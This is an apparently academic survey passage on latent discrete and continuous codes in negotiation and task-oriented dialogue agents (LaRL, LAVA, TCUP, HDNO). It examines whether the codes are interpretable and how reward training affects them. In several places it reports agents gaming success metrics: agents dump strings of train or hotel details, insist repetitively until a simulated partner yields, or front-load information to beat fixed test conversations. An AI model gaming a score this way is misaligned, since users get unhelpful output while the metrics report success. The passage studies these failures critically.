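For example, suppose the items are two books, one hat and two balls, and the agent values the hat at 8, each book at 1 and the balls at nothing. One code might produce a request for the hat and both books, and another a request for the hat alone. If the larger request leads to that deal in half of the simulated conversations and to no deal in the rest, it averages 5 points. If the smaller request succeeds in nine out of ten, it averages 7.2, so the agent asks for the hat alone.

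### Results against models and people

Yarats and Lewis first compared agents trained only to imitate people, without reward training or planning. The plain RNN writes word by word, much like the 2017 agents.

| Agent | Perplexity on human messages | Points against the plain RNN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 5.47 | 5.33 |
| Hierarchical network without codes | 5.21 | 5.37 |
| Ordinary clusters | 5.46 | 4.68 |
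| Codes trained on effects | 5.24 | 6.75 |

Forcing the choice through 50 codes barely increased perplexity compared with the hierarchical network, and it raised the score considerably. The agent with ordinary clusters did worse than the plain RNN, however, so using codes is not enough to improve performance. That agent learned its codes without the separate first stage. The paper prints the same objective for both kinds of code, so it is hard to tell how much of the agent's deficit comes from what its codes had to predict.

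Planning helped more. Against an opponent that didn't plan, the agent with effect codes scored 5.08 without planning, 7.81 with ordinary rollouts and 8.41 when each candidate message came from a different code. The gain from 7.81 to 8.41 suggests that different codes lead to messages with different consequences in the same conversation. Part of that gain might instead come from how the candidates are generated, since the planner writes the most probable message for each code while ordinary rollouts sample theirs.

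Reward training gives cleaner evidence that the codes control behaviour. Yarats and Lewis found that training every parameter on reward raised scores but degraded the language, while training only the high-level policy still raised scores and kept the language close to human. The generator was fixed in the second case, so the improvement can only have come from choosing different codes. That agent repeated a message in 1% of its conversations, compared with 12% for the agent whose parameters were all trained on reward. Zhao and colleagues later reported a similar pattern on this task with LaRL, which earned a reward of 7.27 at a perplexity of 6.14. Word-level training earned 7.61 at a perplexity of 8.23, but ended up with only five distinct replies.

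The advantage was much smaller in 1,415 conversations with people, who averaged 6.64 points when they played each other.

| Training | Effect codes, points against people | Plain RNN, points against people |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.42 | 5.30 |
| With reward | 6.26 | 6.01 |
| With planning | 7.45 | 6.99 |

People also rated the language of the agent with codes slightly higher in all three pairs. But with imitation alone, it scored 0.12 points more than the plain RNN when they played with people, compared with 1.42 points more when both played against the RNN. Yarats and Lewis give no margins of error for the human results, so the smallest difference may be noise. Much of the benefit in the simulated games seems to depend on playing with another model.

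### What the codes were shown to mean

The evidence about what the codes mean is a list of sample messages from five codes, all from negotiations over two books, one hat and two balls. Under one effect code, the speaker says "i want the hat" in one sample, and in the other asks for the hat and offers all the books and balls. Under another, the speaker asks for the hat and a book in one sample, and in the other refuses to give up the hat but offers a book and two balls. Both samples propose the same division. The ordinary clusters look much worse. For example, one contains both a demand for the hat and an offer to give it away.

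These examples are persuasive about what the method can do, but two messages per code are far too few to show how often it succeeds. Yarats and Lewis report no homogeneity or mutual information, and they ran no naming study like the one for LAED. Producing a score would have taken little work. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) parsed offers in the same game with simple rules that pick out the items and their counts, and those offers could have served as the human categories.

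In the samples, messages under both the third and the fifth code ask for the books and one ball, so an engineer who sees code 3 in the log instead of code 5 can't assume that the agent was proposing a different deal. This overlap is unsurprising, because there are 50 codes and only 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 ways to divide two books, one hat and two balls. Some of the spare codes may represent agreement, refusal or questions, and others may reflect differences in how people reply.

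The agent learns 50 separate codes for each set of items, which is a bigger problem for anyone reading the log. Code 7 may mean one thing when there are three balls and another when there are two, because nothing in the training requires its meaning to stay the same. If every set contains at least one item of each type, there are 31 possible sets of five to seven items, and so 1,550 codes to name. The human data contain about 38,000 messages, or roughly 25 per code. That is enough to try to name a typical code, but rare codes would have only a handful of examples, and adding a new type of item would mean naming the codes all over again.

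### Codes seeded from wording: the Latent Intention Dialogue Model

Yarats and Lewis describe their ordinary clusters as closely related to the earlier Latent Intention Dialogue Model. Wen, Miao and colleagues (*Latent Intention Dialogue Models*, 2017) trained that model on 676 conversations about finding a restaurant in Cambridge, with 50, 70 or 100 codes, which they called intentions. A high-level policy picks a code from the state of the conversation, and a generator receives both the code and the state. The code also controls a gate that limits how much of the state reaches the generator, but some information can still bypass the code.

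Learning the codes from scratch was unstable, and the generator tended not to use them. Wen and colleagues therefore labelled some responses automatically. They removed function words such as "the", clustered the responses by their content words, and assigned the most frequent cluster to code 0, the next to code 1, and so on. This labelled 35% to 43% of the responses, and the model learned codes for the rest by the variational method.

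Code 0 started with 138 responses whose content words were "thank" and "goodbye". But in a sample conversation from the trained model, it is among the likely choices at every turn, producing an apology that there are no Indonesian restaurants, a count of restaurants in the east of town, a recommendation, an address with a phone number and finally a goodbye. The starting label is therefore wrong for four of the five turns. Wen and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the randomness of variational training. The design also allows it, because the recognition network and the generator both have access to the state of the conversation, whereas LAED's designers kept that state out of code learning.

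Reward training then adjusted only the high-level policy. The reward favoured responses that improved the success of the dialogue compared with the human response, with a smaller bonus for similar wording. With 100 codes, success on the test conversations rose from 63.2% to 84.6%, so the choice of code clearly affected what the system did. For example, the system began giving out addresses and phone numbers before users asked for them. The scoring, rather than the codes, explains this change. Wen and colleagues point out that the user's side of a test conversation is fixed in advance, so a system scores better by supplying everything early in case the later turns don't fit. Human judges, who could respond to what the system said, rated its success at 92% before reward training and 93% after.

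### Is a consequence a reason?

People explaining a choice often mention what they expected it to achieve. According to *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), most explanations of reinforcement-learning agents leave this out and identify only the features of the current situation that drove the action. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues proposed comparing the consequences an agent expects from its own policy with those of the alternative a user asks about.

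A code that stands for "I get the hat and you get the rest" comes closer to explaining the agent's decision than one that stands for sentences about hats. It still covers only the immediate effect, because the training target is the next message and the deal that would result if the players stopped there. Lewis and colleagues found agents whose offers served a later goal. In one conversation, an agent that valued only the hats asked for the books as well, then conceded them and scored all 10 points. A code for the opening offer would correctly record that the agent asked for the books, but an engineer would naturally and wrongly conclude that the agent valued them.

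Planning explains more of the agent's choice, because the simulated conversations run to the end. In the example with the hat worth 8 points, the agent asked for the hat alone because that request averaged 7.2 points in simulation, against 5 for the larger one. This explanation of the choice between candidates is faithful, since the agent chooses by comparing those averages. It doesn't explain why the high-level policy proposed those codes and not others. Without planning, the agent draws a code from the policy's probabilities, so there is no comparison to report.

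The expected consequences also depend on the simulated partner. He and colleagues trained agents by reward on readable acts such as propose, and those rewarded for their own gain learned to insist on one offer. The acts showed that the agents were insisting, but the cause was their training partner, a model that often gave in after a few turns. People got annoyed instead of giving in, and only 38% of their conversations with this agent in the book, hat and ball game ended in agreement. He and colleagues argue that learned discrete codes let researchers discover acts afterwards but give no control over strategy. The reward-training results support a weaker kind of control, in which changing the code changes the outcome, but the claim is fair if control means that an engineer can set the strategy directly. With readable acts, He and colleagues could write a rule for which item to concede, whereas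 with learned codes someone would first have to find the right code for the items being negotiated.

Later systems still plan ahead but no longer use the codes. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) uses a large language model to propose responses, then simulates what follows as movement through a continuous space of meanings, which makes planning 70 times faster than simulating the text. Other negotiators have no separate layer for strategy. Tabacof and Joglekar trained language models of four sizes as sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), and had to work out from the transcripts what the models had learned from reward. In one training run, the share of negotiations in which the largest model named terms in its opening message rose from 26.0% to 99.7%. But the model that gained most from the same training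 named terms that early in only 20.7% of negotiations, and Tabacof and Joglekar could not tell whether the opening offers caused the gains.

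## Training the choice of code by reward: the LaRL dialogue agent

Yarats and Lewis found that training with reward could improve their negotiating agent just by changing which codes it chose. Zhao and colleagues built LaRL (Latent Action Reinforcement Learning) around this idea and tested it on the same negotiation game and on MultiWOZ. LaRL's generator receives the code but not the conversation, so the code has more control over the words than in LAED or the negotiating agent. Zhao and colleagues did not study what any of the codes mean.

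### Rewarding words and rewarding codes

LaRL first learns by imitating human conversations and then by reward. The reward stage uses REINFORCE, a standard method in which the agent samples its choices. Training then makes those choices more probable if the reward that followed was above a baseline, and less probable if it was below. A word-level agent chooses every word, so its training follows the gradient

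∇J = E[Σ_t Σ_j R_tj ∇ log p(w_tj | w_t,<j, c_t)]

where w_tj is the jth word of turn t, c_t is the context at that turn, and R_tj is the discounted reward that follows, minus the baseline. LaRL chooses one code per turn, so its gradient is

∇J = E[Σ_t R_t ∇ log p(z_t | c_t)]

If the agent speaks ten times in a conversation and uses 15 words each time, word-level training has to spread the credit for a successful booking over 150 word choices, including words like "the". LaRL spreads the credit over ten choices of code, one per turn.

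A LaRL code consists of ten variables with 20 values each. The policy picks the ten values independently of each other given the context, so it has to output only 200 probabilities per turn. Zhao and colleagues also describe the space of codes as much smaller than the vocabulary, which fits the size of this output but not the number of codes. There are 20^10 possible codes, or about 10 trillion, far more than there are words in any vocabulary and too many for a person to list.

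### What freezing the generator preserves

During reward training, LaRL updates only the high-level policy and leaves the generator frozen. Suppose a user has asked for a train, and the policy is deciding between two codes. Code A leads to a question about the day 90% of the time, and code B does so 10% of the time. If the policy picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the agent asks about the day with probability

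0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

If reward shifts the policy to 0.2 and 0.8, this falls to 0.26. The 90% and the 10% do not change, because they depend only on the code and the frozen generator. If an engineer named code A by reading the sentences it produced before reward training, the name still fits afterwards. Word-level training does not guarantee this, since the same parameters determine what the agent decides and how it phrases it.

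The guarantee covers what a code produces, but not where the agent uses it. If an engineer labelled code A "start of a train booking" because it occurred in those conversations, the agent might use it for hotel bookings after training on reward. This training can also lead the policy to choose codes that it never chose while imitating people. The generator's response to such a code is also fixed, but nobody has read it, and it may be nonsense.

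### Results on MultiWOZ and in negotiation

MultiWOZ had no simulated user for the agent to train with, so Zhao and colleagues used the usual test on recorded conversations as a training task, with success in each conversation as the reward.

| Agent | Success | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, imitation only | 61.0% | 18.9 | 3.98 |
| Word-level, after reward | 79.1% | 1.4 | 17.11 |
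| LaRL, imitation only | 57.4% | 19.1 | 4.05 |
| LaRL, after reward | 79.2% | 12.8 | 5.22 |

LaRL's success rate rose by almost 22 points while its generator was frozen and received only the code as input, so the whole gain came from choosing different codes. This is strong evidence that the codes control behaviour.

The LaRL experiment is weaker evidence that word-level training ruins an agent's language. When Wang and colleagues reran both kinds of agent with an updated version of the official scoring script, the word-level agent reached 86.6% success with a BLEU of 14.1, slightly ahead of LaRL's 85.0% and 12.0. In *LAVA* (2020), Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues also used reward to train a model without latents, and it kept a BLEU of 15 at 75.2% success. The collapse to a BLEU of 1.4 in the original experiment therefore seems to depend on details of the training. Zhao and colleagues also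 found that mixing in some imitation repaired the word-level agent's language but limited the reward.

In negotiation, the two agents ended with similar rewards, but the number of distinct responses used across the test games fell from 109 to 5 for the word-level agent and rose from 58 to 202 for LaRL. The word-level agent had learned to keep insisting on the same items until the simulated partner gave in. In one game, it said "I need the hat and ball" three times, and the partner agreed even though it had just said it had to have the hat.

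### Readable language is not a readable decision

Zhao and colleagues took the 202 responses as a sign that LaRL had discovered new strategies. They report that it asked about preferences, made different offers and insisted on key items. But in both of the LaRL games they print, the agent makes an offer, the partner refuses, and the agent rewords the same offer. In one, it asks for the hat and balls, and then asks whether it can have the hat and balls if the partner gets the rest. These count as two distinct responses even though they propose the same split. LaRL may well have learned more strategies than the word-level agent, but the count can't show how many.

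Fluent language can make a decision harder to understand. On MultiWOZ, the word-level agent answered a request for a train with a string of train numbers and days that made little sense. Any reader can see that the agent is gaming the score, which checks whether the right details appear. LaRL answered the same request with the train's number, its departure and arrival times, and an offer to book it. Zhao and colleagues note that LaRL also learned to give more information. A reader would probably think LaRL was being helpful, although the same score had rewarded both agents.

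Reward only loosely explains any single choice of code. A MultiWOZ conversation gets one score, so if it succeeds, training raises the probability of every code in it, including the code behind an irrelevant greeting. Over many conversations, the probability of the codes that help should rise the most. "It chose this code because such choices tend to end in success" is therefore a fair summary of the training, but it may be wrong about a particular turn. The agent also can't learn to choose a code for its effect on the user's reply, because the reply is already written. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this problem context mismatch and proposes replacing the score with a learned evaluator of the conversation.

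### Does the code describe the action or the situation?

Naming LaRL's codes would be much harder than naming LAED's. MultiWOZ has 8,438 training conversations, so even with ten clerk turns in each, fewer than one in 100 million of the possible codes could occur in them. An engineer could instead name the 200 individual values, but that works only if a value means the same thing whatever values the other nine variables take, which Zhao and colleagues didn't test. When Wang and colleagues later clustered the codes that LaRL used, they found many duplicates and no clear meaning.

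Another difficulty is that LaRL assigns codes only to contexts, never to sentences, because Zhao and colleagues trained it without a recognition network. A generator trained on such a network's codes never sees the policy's codes, which it has to use in a live conversation. With this mismatch, the version of LaRL in the table had a perplexity of 12.01. Training the generator directly on the policy's codes lowered it to 4.05.

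Lubis and colleagues suspected that LaRL's codes therefore describe the situation more than the action. For example, code 7 might stand for "the user wants a train and hasn't named a day", and the generator might have learned that clerks in that situation ask for the day. The code would still control the sentence completely, but saying that the agent chose code 7 would only repeat what the user had said, because the generator would turn that situation into a question. To make the agent list the trains instead, reward would have to teach the policy to pick the code for some other situation.

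Their system, LAVA, tries to tie the latent to the response. It first trains an autoencoder, which encodes a clerk's response and rebuilds it without seeing the conversation, much as LAED does. Lubis and colleagues then tried three ways of using it:

- The agent starts from the autoencoder's latent space and generator.
- The agent learns to respond and to rebuild responses at the same time.
- The agent's policy learns to match the autoencoder's codes.

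The last of these worked best. LaRL's penalty pulls the policy towards a uniform distribution over codes, and this version of LAVA replaces it with

β · KL(p(z|c) ‖ q(z|x))

which pulls the policy towards the codes that the autoencoder gives to the human response. After reward training, it reached 83.4% success, compared with 78.2% when Lubis and colleagues reran LaRL.

To see what the latents captured, they used the Calinski–Harabasz index, which is high when points with the same label lie close together and far from points with other labels. They computed it once using domains, such as hotels or trains, as the labels and once using acts.

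| System | Domains, before reward | Domains, after reward | Acts, before reward | Acts, after reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaRL | 93.19 | 121.15 | 23.30 | 17.50 |
| LAVA, matching the autoencoder | 104.92 | 158.00 | 25.28 | 41.75 |
| LAVA, learning both tasks together | 25.37 | 247.92 | 6.64 | 16.85 |

Before reward training, the best version of LAVA was only slightly ahead of LaRL. Reward training then separated LaRL's latents more clearly by domain and less clearly by act, even though its generator stayed frozen. This fits the suspicion that LaRL's codes mostly describe the situation. But the labels seem to describe what the human clerk did at that point, so the score for acts could also fall because the agent learned to do something else there, even though every code still produces the same sentences.

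The index is also harder to interpret than homogeneity because it has no upper limit, so you can't tell from a score of 41.75 how often an engineer would name the act correctly. Lubis and colleagues warn that a very high score can be a bad sign. The 247.92 in the table comes from latents that cluster tightly by domain and lose the differences between acts.

They also moved step by step between two latents, one that produces an offer to book a hotel room and one that produces a taxi confirmation, and generated a response at each step. They describe LAVA's path as smooth, with a consistent underlying action. Most of the responses concern bookings, but the agent also gives a train's reference number, apologises twice that it can't make a booking, and then says that it can. Agreeing to book and refusing to book are opposite actions to someone trying to understand the agent's decision. LaRL's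 responses strayed further from bookings, to restaurant addresses and phone numbers, so LAVA's latents seem better organised. But Lubis and colleagues ran no naming study, and they write that "lack of interpretability and controllability remains a major challenge" for this family of models.

### Codes against Gaussian vectors

Zhao and colleagues also trained LaRL with a Gaussian vector of 200 numbers instead of a code. In negotiation, the best reward with vectors was 6.67, compared with 7.27 for codes, and reward training with vectors was unstable and often diverged. They suspected that this was because the vectors were unbounded. A policy exploring a continuous space can reach regions that the generator was not trained on during imitation, whereas a variable with 20 values limits the policy to those values. LAVA showed the same pattern, with 83.4% success for its best codes and 70.4% for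 its best vectors.

When the policy was trained without the penalty that keeps it close to the prior, however, codes did worse than vectors in negotiation, with a best reward of 4.23 against 4.83. Zhao and colleagues explain that such a policy gives its preferred choices too much probability to explore others. So although the penalty can leave a code with no information during imitation, a small weight on it helps the policy learn from reward.

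Vlastelica, Ernst and Szarvas (2022) challenged the preference for codes in *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies*. Their agent, TCUP, reached 95.9% success on MultiWOZ with Gaussian vectors, and 92.1% with codes. They argued that vectors had done badly in earlier work partly because each training step used a single conversation, which gave a noisy estimate of the gradient. TCUP averages over several conversations and replays earlier responses that succeeded. It also subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy strays from the prior:

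r = success − β · KL(p(z|c) ‖ p(z))

Without these safeguards, the policy learned to pick outlying vectors. When asked for a booking's reference number, one such agent produced a long string of hotel names, reference numbers and phone numbers, and the conversation counted as a success. In some training runs, success was very high while BLEU was effectively zero. The generator was frozen throughout, so freezing it isn't enough to keep the language readable if the policy can choose latents the generator never learned to handle. These failures support Zhao and colleagues' suspicion about unbounded vectors, but TCUP's results show that better training can largely fix the problem.

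TCUP doesn't show which kind of latent performs better. Its vectors had a lower BLEU than its codes, 10.3 against 14.3. Vlastelica and colleagues show that stronger safeguards raise BLEU but reduce success somewhat, so the two versions may just balance success and BLEU differently. The 3.8-point gap in success is also only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 3.3 points that Vlastelica and colleagues found over three runs of LAVA with vectors.

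Language model researchers now disagree about the same choice between discrete and continuous latents. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LEPO*, apply reward directly to the continuous latents a model uses for reasoning. They first add randomness so that the model tries different paths, and they report better results than existing methods for both discrete and latent reasoning. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) argues for discrete latents, partly because they are easier to interpret.

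### What discreteness buys for explanation

Whichever performs better, a code has two practical advantages over a vector for explanation. The same code can recur exactly, which makes the utterances it produces easy to collect. It also has a fixed set of alternatives, so an engineer can test what a variable does by setting it to each of its other 19 values in turn. With a vector, someone has to decide which direction to move in and how far.

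LaRL loses much of the first advantage because it has 10 trillion codes. It keeps the second advantage for each variable, but changing one value can create a combination that the generator has never seen. If the result is a strange sentence, it would be weak evidence of what the value normally means.

A small set of codes isn't enough either. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to models that converse about images. The policy learns from reward to choose among only 128 codes while the generator stays frozen, and on average it scored 4% higher than word-level training. But it picks a new code for every token (a word or part of a word), so a 200-token response involves 200 choices, none of which corresponds to a decision about the response as a whole. The generator also sees the conversation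 and the image, so it can bypass the code, which LaRL had prevented. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their codes "lack interpretability" and that it is unclear what concepts they capture.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* adds a way to turn codes into words, which these systems lack. A separate decoder translates the model's discrete latents into readable reasoning steps, and it trains in parallel so that it doesn't interfere with the model. Engineers therefore don't have to name the codes by hand. But the model doesn't need the translation to reach its answer, so a fluent translation could still be wrong about what the codes contributed. To check it, one would have to change a code and see whether the answer changes as the translation implies.

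## Dialogue acts as options: the HDNO system

Wang and colleagues published HDNO the year after LaRL. Unlike LaRL's designers, they claimed that their system's latents had clear meanings, and their evidence is a scatter plot and 24 sentences. They concluded that the dialogue acts HDNO learns could potentially replace handwritten ones "without losing its explanations". In their abstract for ICLR 2021, a machine learning conference, they again cited the meanings of these acts to show that people can explain the system.

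### A response as an option

HDNO treats every response as an option in the sense of Sutton and colleagues, and every word as a low-level action.

| Part of the option framework | What it is in HDNO |
|---|---|
| State | The context: the conversation, a record of what the user wants, and the database results |
| Option | A latent dialogue act, which is a vector of 200 numbers |
| Policy over options | The high-level policy, which draws the vector from a Gaussian distribution |
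| Policy inside the option | The generator, which picks the next word |
| Termination condition | The end-of-sentence symbol, which the generator can pick like any other word |

In one sample conversation, the user asks for a train between two places. A recurrent network turns the user's message into a vector, and HDNO appends the record of the user's wishes and the result of the database search to form the context vector. Both additions come from the dataset, so the system doesn't have to work them out. A single linear layer then uses the context vector to compute the mean and variance of the Gaussian from which the agent draws its latent vector. The generator starts from the context vector and the latent vector, and writes "what day would you like to travel?"

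The option framework adds less to the explanation of HDNO than its vocabulary suggests. An observer can learn a lot about the door-opening option from where it can start and when it stops. In HDNO, however, a Gaussian gives every latent vector some probability in every context, so no option is tied to a particular kind of situation. All the options also use the same generator and stop at the end of a sentence, so they differ only in their vectors.

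### Training both parts with the same reward

HDNO first learns to imitate the human clerks in MultiWOZ by maximising

E_{z~p(z|c)}[log p(x|z,c)] − β · KL(p(z|c) ‖ N(0,I))

where N(0,I) is a standard Gaussian. This is LaRL's training objective, except that HDNO's generator also receives c. Wang and colleagues intended this stage to give the two parts rough roles, with the high-level policy choosing an act that serves the user's request and the generator putting it into fluent language.

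Reward training then updates both parts. For the high-level policy, the update shifts the Gaussian. If the mean of one component is μ, its standard deviation is σ and the agent draws z, the gradient for the mean is

R · (z − μ) / σ²

where R is the reward that follows. Suppose the mean is 0.5 and the agent draws 0.6. A positive R moves the mean up towards 0.6, and a negative R moves it down. The acts that the agent uses for a given situation can therefore drift gradually through the latent space.

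Wang and colleagues trained the generator at the word level, which LaRL was designed to avoid, with the latent vector as an extra input. Such training can damage an agent's language, so they took two precautions.

One was to update the two parts in turn, holding the generator fixed while the high-level policy learns, then holding the policy fixed while the generator learns. If both change at once, each adapts to a version of the other that no longer exists, and their combined performance can get worse. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that alternating updates reach a local maximum of the reward. But the proof assumes that every update is an improvement, and it shows only that the expected reward rises and levels off. Any bounded rising sequence does that, and it can level off short of a local maximum.

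The experiment supports alternating updates better than the proof does.

| Training on MultiWOZ 2.0 | Inform | Success | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.5% | 62.5% | 19.2 |
| Reward, both parts updated together | 83.2% | 73.5% | 19.8 |
| Reward, parts updated in turn | 96.4% | 84.7% | 18.9 |

LaRL completed about as many tasks in the same comparison, but its BLEU score was much lower. HDNO's advantage at the time was therefore wording closer to that of the human clerks.

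The other precaution was a second reward from a language model, D, which scores how probable each word is after the one before it. The total reward at each step is

r = (1 − α) · r_success + α · log D(w_t | w_{t−1})

The success part of the reward arrives only at the end of a conversation, while the language model scores every word. However, adding the language model made little difference. Without it, success was 84.2% and BLEU was 18.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't clearly beat the alternatives, perhaps because it had learned from a small set of conversations. *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (2021) criticises the choice because HDNO's designers recognised the problem of sparse reward and then resorted to a proxy.

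Both parts receive the same reward, which matters more for explanation. Nothing in this stage keeps the decisions in the high-level policy and the phrasing in the generator. If conversations succeed more often when the response includes a phone number, the generator can learn to add one whenever the context calls for it, whatever vector it receives. LaRL's generator could not learn this because it was frozen.

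### Eight groups of latent vectors

To find out what the latent acts meant, Wang and colleagues sorted the vectors into eight groups with k-means. This method starts with eight centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They plotted the result in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep nearby vectors close together. They picked three system utterances at random from each group and used them to interpret the group.

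The table lists the meanings Wang and colleagues reported, alongside the nearest of the 13 handwritten act types in MultiWOZ. They don't pair the two themselves, so the table matches them by name.

| Group | Meaning reported | Nearest handwritten act |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Goodbye at the end of the service | Bye |
| Green | Goodbye at the end of the service | Bye |
| Orange | Booking trains | Offer booking |
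| Red | Giving the user database results | Inform |
| Brown | Recommending | Recommend |
| Pink | Reporting that a booking failed | Decline booking |
| Grey | Reporting that a booking succeeded | Inform booked |
| Yellow | Asking for more information | Request |

These are sensible categories, and the system found them without any act labels. LaRL's codes had no clear meaning when treated the same way, which counts in HDNO's favour because it shows that the procedure doesn't produce sensible names for every set of latents. But Wang and colleagues read the sentences themselves, and the comparison would be more convincing if the people naming the groups hadn't known which system the sentences came from.

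Three sentences are very few to establish a meaning, though. If only 37% of a group's sentences fitted its name, three chosen at random would still all fit about one time in 20. Pooling all 24 sentences would give a tighter estimate only if the names had been fixed beforehand, but here the names came from the same sentences used as evidence for them. The LAED study avoided this problem by checking each name against new utterances.

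HDNO's limited range of expression also makes the groups easier to name. Nekvinda and Dušek counted 315 different three-word sequences in its responses, about 1.2% of the number in the human ones. In the comparison by Vlastelica and colleagues, HDNO used 103 different words and averaged about 15 words per response. A response of that length contains 13 three-word sequences, so about two dozen responses with no sequence in common would use up all 315. With this much repetition, a handful of HDNO's sentences is likely to look coherent as a group. This is no reason to doubt the names, since a group of nearly identical goodbyes is about saying goodbye, but an engineer could have named most of the groups by sorting the sentences, without looking at the latent vectors.

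Wang and colleagues also chose the number of groups. K-means returns eight groups when set to eight, even if the vectors form a single cloud. With seven, the two goodbye groups might have merged, or they might have stayed apart while two other groups merged. If the agent picks a blue goodbye instead of a green one, an engineer can't tell from the names what it chose between. The groups may really differ, for example if one holds goodbyes after a booking and the other holds goodbyes after a question, or k-means may have split one category in two.

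K-means also draws the boundaries between groups after training. A vector halfway between recommending and reporting database results gets one name or the other based on a boundary that the system doesn't use to produce the sentence.

### Could these groups replace handwritten acts?

Wang and colleagues describe the meanings as "highly correlated" with the handwritten acts, and on that basis suggest that learned acts could replace the handwritten ones. They give no correlation coefficient or other measure of agreement. Their appendix on the subject lists the 13 act types and repeats that the meanings are correlated with them.

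Even with the table's generous matching, only seven of the 13 types have a group. The other six are select, not found, request booking info, welcome, greet, and asking whether the user needs anything else. The orange group is also a doubtful match, because "trains" is a topic rather than a function. Offering a train and reporting a successful train booking are different acts, but both could go in the orange group.

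Some responses in the sample conversations don't fit under a single name. After the user gives a day and an arrival time, HDNO states when a train leaves and arrives, then asks whether to book it. This response could reasonably belong to the group for database results or the one for train bookings. HDNO's next response also combines two acts, giving the travel time and price and asking if the user needs anything else. Since most turns in MultiWOZ have more than one act, a scheme with one name per response will often describe only part of the decision.

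Yamazaki and Aizawa (2021), in *Phrase-Level Action Reinforcement Learning for Neural Dialog Response Generation*, make the related criticism that a single latent for a whole response tends to mix its acts, sentence structure and content. Their main target is LaRL, but they also class HDNO as a system that relies on one global latent. Their own system, PhraseRL, chooses a sequence of discrete states, each of which produces a phrase. For example, one state begins questions and another describes the features of a place. Such phrases are easy to name, and several of them can represent a response that does several things. PhraseRL's states describe the sentence more precisely but lose some of the connection to the decision, because "it chose to begin a question" is further from a reason than "it chose to ask for more information".

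Handwritten acts also contain details that HDNO's groups lack. In another sample conversation, a user wants a taxi, and HDNO asks first for the departure time and then for the destination. Both questions fit the yellow group, but handwritten acts would distinguish them. The vectors inside that group may well differ in a way that determines which detail the agent asks for, but nobody has shown that they do. Wang and colleagues left giving each component of the vector its own meaning to future work. They describe β as a control on this separation, but they set it to 0.01 on MultiWOZ 2.0, so the pull towards a Gaussian with independent components was weak.

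### Whether the words depend on the latent

Wang and colleagues gave HDNO's generator the context to satisfy the option framework, in which the policy inside an option can observe the state. This is reasonable, since a robot that has chosen to open a door still has to see where the knob is. But access to the context also lets the generator bypass the dialogue act, and the training objective does little to discourage this.

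The high-level policy draws z from the context alone. Once the generator knows c, z therefore contains no further information about what the human clerk said:

p(x|z,c) = p(x|c)

A sufficiently flexible generator can reach the best possible imitation score by ignoring z. The high-level policy can then use a standard Gaussian for every context, which reduces the penalty to zero. So in the ideal solution to the imitation stage, the latent carries no information and has no effect on the response. LaRL's objective has no such solution, because z is its generator's only source of information about the conversation. In LAED, the codes came from the response, so they could give the generator information that the context didn't contain.

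HDNO evidently didn't reach this solution in full. If its vectors had been pure noise, each group would have contained a random mixture of sentences, and Wang and colleagues would have struggled to name any of them. Real networks have limited capacity, and a second, processed version of the context may help a generator. But the groups show only that the vectors vary with the situation. They would look just as tidy if the generator wrote its goodbyes entirely from the context and the high-level policy happened to put all the situations that call for one in the same region.

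In PhraseRL, Yamazaki and Aizawa warn of the same risk, that a recurrent generator may rely completely on the context and ignore the latent state if the context is informative enough. To prevent this, they compressed the context into a set of discrete variables before passing it to the generator. This version scored better on every measure than the one with a continuous context vector, and reward training improved it faster. HDNO passes on its context as a continuous vector, without such a restriction.

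An engineer could test what a vector controls in the taxi conversation by taking the one behind "what time would you like to leave?" and giving it to the generator in the next turn, where HDNO originally asked for the destination. If the agent asks for the time again, the vector determines which detail it requests. If it asks for the destination, the vector might stand for asking about whatever is missing, or it might have no effect. To distinguish these, the engineer could insert a vector from one of the goodbye groups. If the agent still asked for the destination, the context would be determining its decision.

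Unlike LaRL's scores, HDNO's can't replace this test. HDNO's success rate rose by over 22 points during reward training, but the generator was learning at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing better acts.

### Acts, situations and shifting meanings

During imitation, HDNO's latents come only from contexts, so the groups may classify situations instead of acts, as Lubis and colleagues suspected of LaRL. The mean of each latent vector is a linear function of the context vector, so if contexts in which users say thank you are already close together, their latents probably will be too. Running k-means on the context vectors would have been a useful control. If it had produced the same eight groups, the high-level policy would have added nothing to the explanation.

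Lubis and colleagues measured clustering in a close relative of HDNO, the version of LaRL with Gaussian vectors. During reward training, its Calinski–Harabasz index rose from 47.86 to 71.49 for domains, but only from 13.04 to 13.25 for acts. Part of the gap between domains and acts is expected because there are fewer domains and their names appear in the text. Still, reward training made these latents more informative about the conversation's subject and hardly changed how well they separated the acts. HDNO may behave differently because its generator also learns from reward, but names based on three sentences are too little evidence to tell.

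Training the generator can also change what a vector means. According to Wang and colleagues, the high-level policy may start choosing vectors that produce clumsy sentences when it learns from reward, and the next update to the generator is supposed to repair the language. This repair changes the words that a vector produces in a given context. If an engineer had named a region "recommend" after the imitation stage, the high-level policy could start choosing vectors from that region for train bookings, and the generator could learn to produce sentences about train bookings from them.

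The names that Wang and colleagues gave can still hold if the vectors and the sentences came from the same finished system, but they apply only to that system. After any further training, someone would have to group the vectors and read the sentences again, whereas handwritten acts keep their definitions.

Experiments with TCUP show that reward can also blur Gaussian groups. Vlastelica and colleagues found clear clusters by domain after imitation, but reward training without safeguards made them hard to separate. When they replayed earlier successful responses during training, the clusters became more specialised. HDNO applies its penalty for straying from the standard Gaussian only during imitation and relies on the generator to adapt afterwards. The BLEU scores suggest that this protected HDNO's language, but it is unclear what happened to the groups. Drawing the same plot before and after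 reward training would have helped to answer this.

### Why this act, and what comes next

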